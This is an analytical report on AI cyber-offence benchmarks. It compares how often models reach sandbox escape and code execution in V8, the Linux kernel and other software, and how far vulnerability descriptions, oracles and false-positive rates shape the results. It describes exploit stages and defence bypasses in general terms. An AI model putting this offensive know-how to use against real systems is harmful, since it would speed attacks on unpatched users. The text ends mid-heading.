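| Stage | What it grants | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
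|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the code (2 flags) | The input runs the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the flaw (3) | The unfixed version crashes or otherwise behaves differently from the fixed one | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Control inside the engine (4) | The attacker can manipulate V8's objects and memory, but only within its sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Control outside the sandbox (5) | The attacker can locate, read or change memory in the rest of the process | 21 | 2 | 0 |
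| Taking over: redirecting the program | The attacker decides where the program goes next | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Taking over: code execution | The attacker runs code of their choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview has a moderate lead over GPT-5.5, 37 flaws to 27, when only crashes and similar differences are counted. It leads 18 to 0 on code execution, although GPT-5.5 did achieve code execution on one flaw when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. A crash test would therefore rank the two models correctly but miss most of the difference between them. Lee and Brumley found that the typical public model could trigger flaws, and sometimes gain control inside the engine, but did not get past the sandbox. Most failed attempts ended before the turn limit, which suggests that more turns alone would not have helped much.

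Tests that look for crashes can also miss serious flaws. V8 contains a compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. Flaws in this compiler rarely cause a crash, because they make it produce wrong code that may run without any visible error. Mythos Preview nevertheless achieved code execution on three of these flaws.

ExploitBench checks most of the later steps with random secrets. To prove that it can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, an exploit must return a number the grader has just hidden there. The grader repeats the check three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. Across the main runs, 429 submitted inputs relied on fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit that way. These checks make it hard to pass by copying an exploit from a published write-up, although a model can still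 benefit from having read how one works.

Experts sometimes misjudge which flaws lead to a full attack. Lee and the developer of an existing exploit had privately discussed one route and rejected it as too complex to work reliably, but Mythos Preview then made it work.

### Results with defences off and on

ExploitGym measures the same transition on more kinds of software. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), it began when the Berkeley group that built CyberGym and a group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy found they were planning the same test. Of its 898 instances, 520 come from ordinary programs and libraries such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 from V8, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

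In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues turned off several defences that real systems normally have. One of these loads code and data at random places in memory, so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. Another puts a secret value next to sensitive data and stops the program if the value changes. For V8 they also turned off the sandbox. They then turned the defences back on and had each model retry the instances it had solved:

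| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The defences eliminated 71% of Mythos Preview's successes, 83% of GPT-5.5's and 94% of GPT-5.4's. Scores with the defences off therefore overstate what every model could do to a normally protected program, especially for the weaker models. Some of the drop may be bad luck, because the models retried only what they had already solved, but luck is unlikely to explain four models going from 38 successes to none.

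In one of GPT-5.4's successes, the input it received crashed only a debugging build of V8, while the ordinary build reported a harmless error. With the defences off, GPT-5.4 worked out why the flaw occurred and used it to execute code on the ordinary build, but it could not do so with the defences on.

A single total can hide which model is better at attacking a particular kind of target. GPT-5.5 solved fewer instances than Mythos Preview overall but nearly twice as many in the kernel, and it stayed ahead there when the defences were on. The kernel is in some ways the hardest of the three targets, because other processes keep changing the memory that the attacker is trying to arrange, and a failed attempt leaves few clues.

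Benchmarks built from flaws in the same software can produce very different scores. With defences on, Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench (44%), but on only 17 of 185 in ExploitGym (9%). ExploitBench gave it the patch and three attempts, while ExploitGym gave it an input that triggered the flaw and two hours per attempt. The choice of flaws probably matters at least as much. Epoch AI describes the flaws in ExploitBench as known or strongly suspected to allow code execution, whereas ExploitGym did not filter its flaws this way.

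Many of the ExploitGym instances may be impossible. Its designers told Epoch AI in private correspondence that they thought 60 to 70% of the flaws would permit code execution with the defences off. At the midpoint of that range, about 584 instances would be solvable, and Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be 27% of those, compared with 17% of the whole set. The designers' estimate is an expert guess, since no one has a working exploit for every instance. All the runs in the study together solved 239 instances, and no one knows how many of the others are solvable.

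Impossible tasks also make failures hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they had decided that a flaw could not be exploited. They would have been right on perhaps a third of the instances, but the benchmark scores stopping on those the same as giving up on a solvable task.

The official totals also leave out some successful exploits, because ExploitGym's judge rejects any flag captured through a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 passed this check, and GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 passed. In many of the other cases, the model had found a more useful flaw close to the intended one. Sometimes it had concluded that the intended flaw was a dead end and searched the rest of the program. An assessment of the risk of attacks should probably include these successes, and counting them cuts Mythos Preview's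 lead over GPT-5.5 from 37 flags to 16. The check is still useful for comparing models on a fixed task and for showing defenders how serious a particular flaw is.

### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. If 60 to 70% of ExploitGym's instances are solvable, as estimated, and OpenAI ran the whole set, Astra solved roughly two thirds of the solvable ones.

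To calculate an ExploitBench score, OpenAI counts the distinct flags that a model earns on each flaw over five attempts, divides by 16 and averages the results over the 41 flaws. Code execution on any attempt counts as all 16 flags. The score is not the share of flaws exploited, because a model that always gained control inside the engine but never escaped the sandbox could earn nine flags per flaw and score 56% without a single full attack. A model can get 16 out of 16 only by achieving code execution, so Astra must have done this at least once on every flaw. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

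OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because the flaws are old and Astra may have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different known vulnerability in the same version of V8. This case suggests that evaluators do need to verify separately which flaw a model used, although Lee and Brumley had argued that their automatic checks made this unnecessary. Those checks confirm that the attacker has gained an ability, but not how.

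To reduce the effect of memorization, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 high-severity V8 flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The flaws became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

The fall from 100% to 39% could reflect a change in scoring as well as memorization. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of code execution and does not mention partial credit. Neither 39% nor 5.5% is a whole number of flaws out of 20, so the figures are probably averages over repeated attempts, which would be lower than a score that takes the best of five attempts. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit. Comparing the two models on the same set of flaws avoids these problems. The new set is much more informative for this comparison, because Astra's score is seven times Sol's on the new flaws and only 1.3 times Sol's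 on the old ones.

During this test, Astra also found two zero-days in the strict sense and used them in its exploits. The 39% therefore reflects both exploiting the supplied flaws and finding others, though the discoveries may matter more for judging how dangerous Astra is.

A perfect score is also weak evidence that a model could attack a complete browser. OpenAI notes that ExploitBench runs V8 without the rest of Chrome. An attacker who achieved code execution in V8 would normally still be confined by the browser's other barriers. Lee and Brumley deliberately leave out two more parts of a real attack. One is making the exploit do something useful, such as staying on the machine unnoticed. The other is making it work when the attacker doesn't know exactly which version the victim is running. They warn against reading the scores as the success rate of deployed attacks.

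### What the tests keep and what they remove

One kind of real attack also starts from a known flaw, so using one in a benchmark does not simplify the task. When developers publish a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and attack people who haven't updated yet. *CyberGym* notes that attackers do this routinely. ExploitBench closely imitates the technical part of this work, including the patch. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw of this kind. Good results on these tests are fairly direct evidence that a model could help turn newly published patches into attacks, leaving users less time to update.

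These benchmarks are much weaker evidence about attacks that begin without a known flaw. Someone else has already chosen the project, established that it contains a flaw and, in ExploitGym, supplied an input that triggers it. The model still has to understand a real codebase, often hundreds of thousands of lines long, and work with a flaw that nobody designed to be solvable. An attacker without a known flaw also has to decide which software is worth attacking and may spend days on code that contains nothing useful. In FrontierCyber, where Irregular left more of this work to the model, Astra solved 38% of the challenges in the same month that it scored 100% on ExploitBench.

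The choice of past flaws also introduces a bias. OSS-Fuzz finds flaws that random inputs can reach and that cause a visible failure, which are not necessarily the ones attackers would want. In ExploitGym, models had more success with V8 flaws reported by people than with those found by Google's fuzzer. Wang and colleagues think this is because people tend to report more serious flaws with a clearer use. A benchmark made up mostly of fuzzer findings could therefore understate how well a model would exploit flaws chosen by a skilled attacker.

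These benchmarks are least useful for measuring how well models find vulnerabilities. In June 2026, Epoch AI collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measured how well models build exploits, but it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code.

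## How much does success depend on being given the vulnerability description?

In the first well-documented test, success depended almost entirely on having the vulnerability description. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on copies of real software containing 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are public but that some users have not yet patched. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when it could read the CVE description and one (7%) when it could not. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none, even with the description.

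The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked, and a single run succeeded only 40% of the time. With only 15 flaws tested, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for the 13 exploited with the description, and from about 0% to 32% for the one exploited without it. These ranges don't overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap, but its true size could be very different. The researchers also kept only flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce, which may not be typical.

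GPT-4 may also have had help from public write-ups. It exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended, so memory can't explain the result. But the agent could also search the web. A description gives it something to search for, and the search might turn up a working exploit, much as agents with a search tool copied flags for old CTF challenges.

Without the description, GPT-4 struggled both to find vulnerabilities and to exploit the ones it found. It identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. It also tended to try variations on one type of attack without switching to another. It took slightly fewer actions per run than it did with the description (about 21 against 24), even though it had much more to search.

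### What a description tells an attacker

A vulnerability description combines several pieces of information that a test could supply separately. It confirms that a flaw exists, so the attacker knows there is something to find. It usually gives the flaw's rough location and type, so the attacker knows what kind of mistake to look for. Sometimes it includes the trigger, the condition an input must meet to set off the flaw.

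Descriptions vary a lot in how much of this they include. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a WordPress plugin whose CVE entry names the plugin and the type of mistake, a missing permission check, but identifies the affected code only as "multiple functions". An example in *CyberGym* is much more specific, naming both the vulnerable function and the malformed part of an image file that triggers the flaw, though the model still had to build a file that was valid in every other respect. CyberGym's descriptions have a median length of only 24 words.

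The hardest information to withhold is that a flaw exists. Even without the vulnerability description, CVE-Bench gives the model a particular application to attack and a list of eight possible goals, such as reading a secret database table, which suggests that at least one is achievable.

### Experiments that vary the information

CVE-Bench, which shares three of the GPT-4 study's four authors, tested GPT-4o in three harnesses on 40 critical flaws in web applications. In five attempts, the agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without a description and up to 25% with one. (The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best result *with* a description, so the second figure is uncertain.) The gap was 12 points, compared with 80 in the earlier study, mainly because the success rate with a description was much lower. The flaws, harnesses and grading also differed, so the smaller gap is not evidence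 that newer models depend less on descriptions.

One harness, AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that it sometimes discovered an easier flaw than the one in the CVE entry. In a payroll application, for example, it got in through the login form, while the published flaw was on another page. CVE-Bench gives credit for any attack that achieves one of the eight goals, so a description can steer a model away from the easiest attack.

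CyberGym has four levels of information. At level 0, the model gets only the unpatched code. Level 1, the main version of the test, adds the vulnerability description. Level 2 adds a crash report showing which functions and lines were involved, and level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1, and did far better with the crash report and the patch. On the 142 flaws that became public after its training data ends, it reproduced five without the description and eight with it. The difference is smaller than in the full set, but the counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

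Level 0 has the opposite scoring problem to CVE-Bench. The model can look for any flaw, but the 3.5% counts only the one the benchmark's designers had in mind, so it probably understates what GPT-4.1 could find.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 flaws for which companies and open-source projects had paid rewards, called bug bounties, of up to $30,485. They gave eight agents progressively more information:

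1. nothing about the flaw;
2. its type, from a public list called the Common Weakness Enumeration;
3. its type and the title of the original bug report;
4. the full report, including steps to reproduce the flaw.

With up to three attempts per task, the eight agents solved between 0% and 12.5% of the tasks at the first step and between 32.5% and 67.5% at the last. Some of this improvement may not come from the report. At the last step the agents also received a program that checks for one specific exploit, which gave them a defined goal, and any other details they needed to write that exploit.

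The second step measures how much knowing the vulnerability type helps. Knowing it raised the total value of the bounties that the eight agents found from $9,700 to $18,705, counting each bounty once for every agent that found it. Counting each bounty only once, the total rose from $5,825 to $8,830. Six agents' totals rose and two fell, and a few expensive bounties can change these totals a lot.

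Even so, an attacker could find the vulnerability type by brute force, since Zhang and colleagues point out that the list has fewer than 1,000 types. Their runs at this step cost an average of about $3 per agent and task, which suggests that trying every type would cost around $3,000 per target at 2025 prices. A location is much harder to guess this way, because a large program has far more places to look.

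### Has the gap narrowed?

OpenAI has run CVE-Bench on several models without giving them the description or the application's source code, so they had to probe the running application from outside. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reported a significant improvement over OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI credited the model's ability to keep working after filling its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. This allowed an "almost brute-force approach" of running many commands and trying different tools, which GPT-4 had failed to do in 2024. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported average single-attempt success rates of 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

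In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both settings on four models with publicly available weights. They compared a simple harness with their own, also called CyberEvolver, which diagnoses each failed attempt and rewrites the agent's instructions and tools before the next. The table gives their results for Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four, alongside the earlier results. "With" refers to the fullest description of the flaw for BountyBench and to level 1 for CyberGym.

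| Test and year of publication | Model | Attempts | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 5 | 7% | 87% |
| CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, best harness | 5 | 13% | 25% |
| BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0% | 55% |
| BountyBench, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, custom harness | 3 | 5% | 67.5% |
| BountyBench, 2025 | o3, Codex harness | 3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
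| *CyberGym*, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1 | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| CVE-Bench 1.0, OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 1 | 87% | not run |
| CVE-Bench 1.0, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 | 90% | not run |
| CVE-Bench 2.1, Fan and colleagues, 2026 | Kimi K2.5, simple harness | 1 | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| CVE-Bench 2.1, 2026 | Kimi K2.5, simple harness | 16 | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| CVE-Bench 2.1, 2026 | Kimi K2.5, CyberEvolver | up to 16 | 37.5% | 45.0% |

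On CVE-Bench, the gap between scores with and without the vulnerability description has narrowed for OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not test them with the description, but a model that already scores 90% without it can gain at most ten percentage points from having it.

This benchmark is a favourable case, though. OpenAI's security experts consider its flaws relatively straightforward, and OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks. The flaws also became public in May and June 2024, about 20 months before OpenAI published the 90% score, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have remembered some of them, which would amount to having a description. Memory mattered less in some other tests. In BountyBench, the flaws that agents found without help were worth $9,700 in bounties, and $7,920 of that was for flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends. The same may not be true of a newer model tested on an older benchmark.

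In the open-weight results, the size of the gap also depends on the number of attempts. In a single attempt, the simple harness solved 14.9% of tasks without a description and 18.9% with one, averaged over the four models. With 16 attempts, the averages were 16.9% and 30.6%. Repeated attempts barely helped without a description, perhaps because the models kept trying the same obvious ideas. CyberEvolver, which changes its approach after failing, averaged 30.6% without a description. The simple harness needed a description and 16 attempts to reach the same average, so a better search can make up for some of the missing information.

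It is much less clear whether the gap has narrowed on harder software. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives CyberGym scores of 81.8% to 85.6% for three 2026 models, up from GPT-4.1's 9.4%. These scores are from the main version of the test, which provides the description. If the success rate without the description has risen more slowly, the gap on CyberGym could now be much wider than its six points in 2025.

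*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gives some idea of how well current models do without descriptions on a hard target. Seven models searched compiled parts of the Windows kernel and together found 58 of 228 known flaws (25%) in the main experiment. They also found flaws outside that list, so the 25% measures how much of the list they covered, not how often a search turned up something useful. Flaws fixed after a model's training data ends were about as likely to be found as older ones (odds ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.83). This gives no sign that remembering flaws from training helped the models, but the interval is too wide to rule it out.

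The Windows study also suggests that knowing a flaw's location may not be enough to find it. Zhipu AI's GLM found one previously unknown flaw in a function that all six other models had also looked at early in their runs, apparently without recognising the problem. A description that named the function but not the mistake might have helped them very little.

### Which setting matches which attacker?

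An attacker who exploits a published flaw has the description and, for open-source software, usually the patch too. CyberGym's level 3 is the closest match to this situation, so scores from level 1 may understate the danger.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) cites figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, on 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, while the first known exploitation of the other 71% came after a description was public. The true share of zero-day attacks is probably higher, because careful attackers may use a zero-day without anyone noticing.

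Defenders may also have less time to patch than they used to. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that the average time to exploitation in the EU's vulnerability database fell from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to five days for those published in 2026. Much of that fall must be an artefact of the data ending on 1 July 2026. A flaw published that year could appear only if attackers exploited it within six months, whereas they had about eight years to exploit one published in 2018. But if attackers really are getting faster, it matters more how quickly a model can turn a description into an exploit, and a test that provides the description is the right way to measure that.

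The same test is misleading about zero-days, one of the two routes to OpenAI's "Critical" rating, because no description of them exists. Results on described flaws can greatly overstate a model's ability to find flaws without a description. On BountyBench, GPT-4.1 exploited 55% of the flaws when given the full report but found none when given no information.

The ranking of models may also depend on whether they are given the description. Across BountyBench's eight agents, the rank correlation between success with no information and success with the full report is about 0.24. For example, o3 in the Codex harness was the best at finding flaws but came fourth at exploiting described ones. Each agent found between zero and five flaws without information, so one more find could change the order, and the true correlation might be considerably higher.

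A model that fails to exploit a particular flaw when given its description would usually fail without the description too. This inference is less safe for a whole application, because an attacker can choose a different flaw, as AutoGPT did.

Withholding the description of a public flaw doesn't exactly match the situation of an attacker who exploits known flaws or one who hunts for zero-days. The first, on finding a company running an old WordPress plugin, can look up its flaws, while the second has no assurance that there is anything to find. This setting is best understood as a controlled test of discovery, possible because the graders already know an answer. Researchers are building larger tests of this kind. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 real flaws from 139 projects to test the whole process from discovery to repair. Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the model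 more of an attacker's freedom, since some of its challenges call for a new vulnerability and others for a known one that works in a realistic configuration.

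## What changes when no one guarantees that there is a flaw to find?

Unlike real software, a CTF comes with a guarantee that there is a way in and a flag that signals when the solver can stop. The solver still has both when the vulnerability description is withheld.

When a flaw is guaranteed, a CTF player can search by elimination. If the flaw could be in five places and four of them are sound, it must be in the fifth, even if the code there looks correct. In production software, the fifth may be sound too. The guarantee also justifies persistence, because a player who has found nothing after ten hours knows they have missed something. A researcher examining a real software library doesn't know that, and has to decide whether to keep looking or try other software.

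Without that guarantee, the cost of a success includes more than the run that succeeded. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in which Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times for just under $20,000 in total. The most serious find, a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, came from a run that cost less than $50. If OpenBSD were a CTF challenge, a tester might report $50 as the price of a solve. But nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the price of the find has to include the other runs, which turned up several dozen further findings. To avoid wasting runs, Anthropic first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then started with the highest-rated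 files.

### Ten web challenges, with and without a target

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* gives some idea of the cost of not telling an agent where to look. Irregular and Wiz, a cloud-security company, built ten challenges modelled on real break-ins, including ones at a bank and an airline. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the address of a website and told them to find its vulnerability and retrieve a flag. All three models solved the same nine challenges. Including the cost of failed runs, a success cost less than $1 on six challenges and $1 to $10 on the other three.

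The testers then asked the agents to find vulnerabilities anywhere on the domain that hosted the challenges. The agents often found several flags but not all nine, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as before. They jumped from site to site, tried superficial attacks and were less likely to follow up a promising lead, whereas a human tester narrowed the search after finding something interesting.

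A success still cost no more than about $10, so the broader search alone did not make these attacks expensive. But although the agents were no longer told where to look, the domain still contained many planted flaws, and a flag confirmed each success. Wiz Research and Irregular expect real targets to be harder. They observed that, without a clear sign of success, agents reported more flaws that did not exist, exaggerated minor ones and had trouble recognising which kinds of access mattered, but the researchers give no figures.

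They also tried an agent on a real incident. Wiz's monitoring had flagged suspicious activity on a customer's server, so somebody had probably found a way in. The agent started with three directories from an earlier scan. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, mostly sophisticated attacks on those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator reasoned from the alert that something had to be hidden elsewhere, scanned a much longer list of addresses and found an exposed management page in about five minutes.

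The investigator was thinking like a CTF player, who responds to failure by looking somewhere else. The comparison was uneven, because the investigator had watched the agent fail and the agent had started from a misleading list. This is only one case, but it suggests that a guarantee that a flaw exists helps only a solver that changes its search in response.

### Repeated attempts without a flag

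On a real target, a high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes a test in which no automatic check could do this. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of the Linux kernel that contained a flaw he had already found by hand. The prompt named the type of flaw to look for and strongly encouraged the model to report nothing rather than report a false flaw.

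o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, concluded that there was no flaw in 66 and reported a flaw that was not real in 28. (These add up to 102, so at least one of the figures is slightly off.) About 22% of its reports were therefore correct. At that rate, ten runs would find the flaw at least once with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, but would also produce about three false reports. Twenty runs would raise the probability to 81% and the number of false reports to between five and six. On a CTF, the extra attempts would cost only money, because the grader discards wrong flags. Here somebody has to read every report.

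The ratio of real to false findings got much worse with more code. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, and he estimates that there was about one real finding for every 50 false ones. But another of o3's reports described a similar flaw that he had not known about, a zero-day. A test that scored o3 only on the known flaw would have given it 1% and missed this more important result, which Heelan found only by going through the output.

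o3 is an old model now. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a false positive rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which was using Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber on its own products. If that means that 30% of the reports were wrong, it is a big improvement on Heelan's 78%. The rate fell further as the company taught the models about the software they were searching. Palo Alto Networks knows its own products well, though, and an outsider might not do as well.

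### Why rare flaws produce mostly false reports

A good detector can still produce mostly false reports if flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed, and a model reads every function. It flags 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It then produces 9 true reports and about 500 false ones (5% of 9,990), so less than 2% of its reports are correct. This share is called precision. If p is the proportion of functions that are flawed, d the proportion of flawed functions the model flags and f the proportion of sound functions it flags:

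precision = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Now suppose the model must back up each report by running the program and making it fail, and this check removes 99% of the false reports. About five false reports remain alongside the nine true ones, and precision rises to about 64%. The table also shows how the original detector would perform on a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound functions.

| Situation | True reports | False reports | Precision |
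|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed functions among 10,000, reading only | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| The same, after the execution check | 9 | about 5 | 64% |
| 10 flawed and 10 sound functions, reading only | 9 | 0.5 on average | 95% |

The first and last rows describe the same detector. It would look excellent on a balanced test but be close to useless on the whole program without a way to check its reports. A CTF has an even higher share of flawed targets than a balanced test, because every target in it is flawed.

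The example assumes that the check keeps all nine true reports, which is optimistic because noticing a flaw in code is often easier than writing an input that triggers it. If the model could trigger only five of the nine flaws, the check would discard four true reports and leave five true and five false ones, for a precision of 50%.

### AISLE's tests on flawed and patched code

Few published tests measure how often models flag sound code, but AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, ended up doing so in April 2026. Anthropic had just announced that Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, gave the flawed function to eight small or cheap models, with some explanation of what it did and which input came from the network. All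 eight found the flaw. Fort argues from this that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. That conclusion favors AISLE, which competes with Anthropic.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the patched version of the function. AISLE tested six models three times on each version. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the patched version in 12 of 18, and three models flagged it every time. A model that always answers "vulnerable" would have scored 100% on the original test.

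If the models wrongly flagged two thirds of all sound functions, a search of the imaginary 10,000-function program would produce 10 true reports and more than 6,600 false ones. The real rate is probably much lower, because patched code is unusually hard to judge. It looks almost the same as the flawed version, while most ordinary functions contain nothing as suspicious. The prompts also encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities.

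Large models made false reports too. Fort also showed more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable to a well-known database attack but actually discards the attacker's input. Most of the models, including many large ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, failed to recognise this clearly, although Claude Opus 4.6 got it right. The perfect detection rate also depended on choosing a flaw that was fairly easy to recognise. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of eight models worked out the whole problem, and another called the code robust.

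Fort accepts that these results are an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided search, because they were given the right function. Fort's *System Over Model* therefore describes a simple scanner that reads a whole file and then has a model review each finding several times before reporting it. The scanner does not run the code. AISLE tried it on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw. The table shows how many times out of three runs each model reported the flaw. A dash means AISLE did not include the model in that test.

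| Model | Function alone, flawed | Function alone, patched | Whole file with review, flawed | Whole file with review, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 | 2 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | – | – | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | – | 2 | 0 |
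| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

For the three models in both tests, false reports fell from four in nine runs to one, but detections also fell, from nine to six. The review probably explains much of both changes, although the models also had more code to read. The last column counts only reports of the original flaw, so the scanner may have raised other false alarms in the same file that no one recorded.

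AISLE then ran the scanner over roughly 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel. Hundreds of findings survived the review, and AISLE looked closely at only the 30 to 40 it ranked highest by confidence. Some of those were real, but nobody checked the rest, so the scan's precision is unknown.

An outside test suggests that the precision of AISLE's scanner may be low. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who sells a course on this kind of work, ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the showcase flaw. Using Google's Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 157 candidates and passed 30 as valid following several rounds of AI review. After checking all 30 against the source code, clearbluejar found one real defect, which was not the showcase flaw. Precision was therefore about 3%.

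clearbluejar then added a step that made the model trace each finding back to a place where an attacker could supply input. This cut the 30 findings to five. At most one of the five can have been real, so precision was still no higher than 20%, but five reports take much less time to read. When clearbluejar gave the new step the showcase flaw separately, the step kept it in all five runs.

In the first run, Gemma missed the flaw after assuming a safety check that the code does not contain. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of that file 17 times, Gemma found the flaw every time, so the first miss was bad luck. A single run on each target is a poor measure of what a model can detect, and on software with no known flaws, nobody would have had a reason to repeat the scan.

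### Which flaws come with an oracle?

In AISLE's scanner, one model checks what another has written by reading it, so the result is an opinion. For memory errors, a sanitizer provides a much better check. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. They had also seen no false positives among Mythos Preview's findings in FFmpeg, a widely used video library.

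A sanitizer confirms that an error happened but not that it matters. One of the FFmpeg findings was a real, 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic thinks would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Anthropic's process therefore ends with another AI agent judging whether each confirmed flaw is also interesting, which is again a matter of opinion.

Logic flaws have no such alarm. If a login function lets in people who have no account, the program does not crash or touch forbidden memory, because it is doing what its code says. The behaviour is a flaw only because the owner wanted something else. Authorisation flaws are similar, since whether a user may read a given record depends on the owner's rules. Design flaws are harder still, because the code may follow its specification perfectly and the specification may be wrong. Carlini and colleagues accept that they lose their near-perfect check when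 they look for logic flaws. Mythos Preview still found some, including a critical one that bypasses certificate checks in a cryptography library, so models can discover such flaws without that check, but confirming them takes more human work.

Testers can sometimes build the missing oracle. To test authorisation, they can put a secret in one user's account and check whether an attacker can read it from another account. CVE-Bench does something similar with its eight goals, and every web CTF does it with a flag. This works for rules that somebody has written down, but it doesn't help with flaws that arise because nobody thought of the rule.

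Success on tests with an oracle should therefore carry over best to memory errors in software that an attacker can run privately. The attacker can compile the program with the same sanitizer, try thousands of inputs and ignore everything that does not crash. Heelan writes in a comment below his post that it does not matter if 99% of a model's output is nonsense when there is a way to verify results. Success should carry over less well to logic flaws, and least well to those in a live service, where the attacker cannot experiment in private. An intruder who wants a particular database has an oracle of sorts, because the data either arrives or does not, but every failed attempt may alert the defenders.

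False reports affect defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one report that works and can discard the rest, while a maintainer has to spend time on the false ones. The developer of curl had to do this with Mythos Preview, which, according to Axios, found one minor flaw in curl and reported several false positives. Low precision on real software is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, particularly where an attacker can easily check which reports work.

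### Reading a zero

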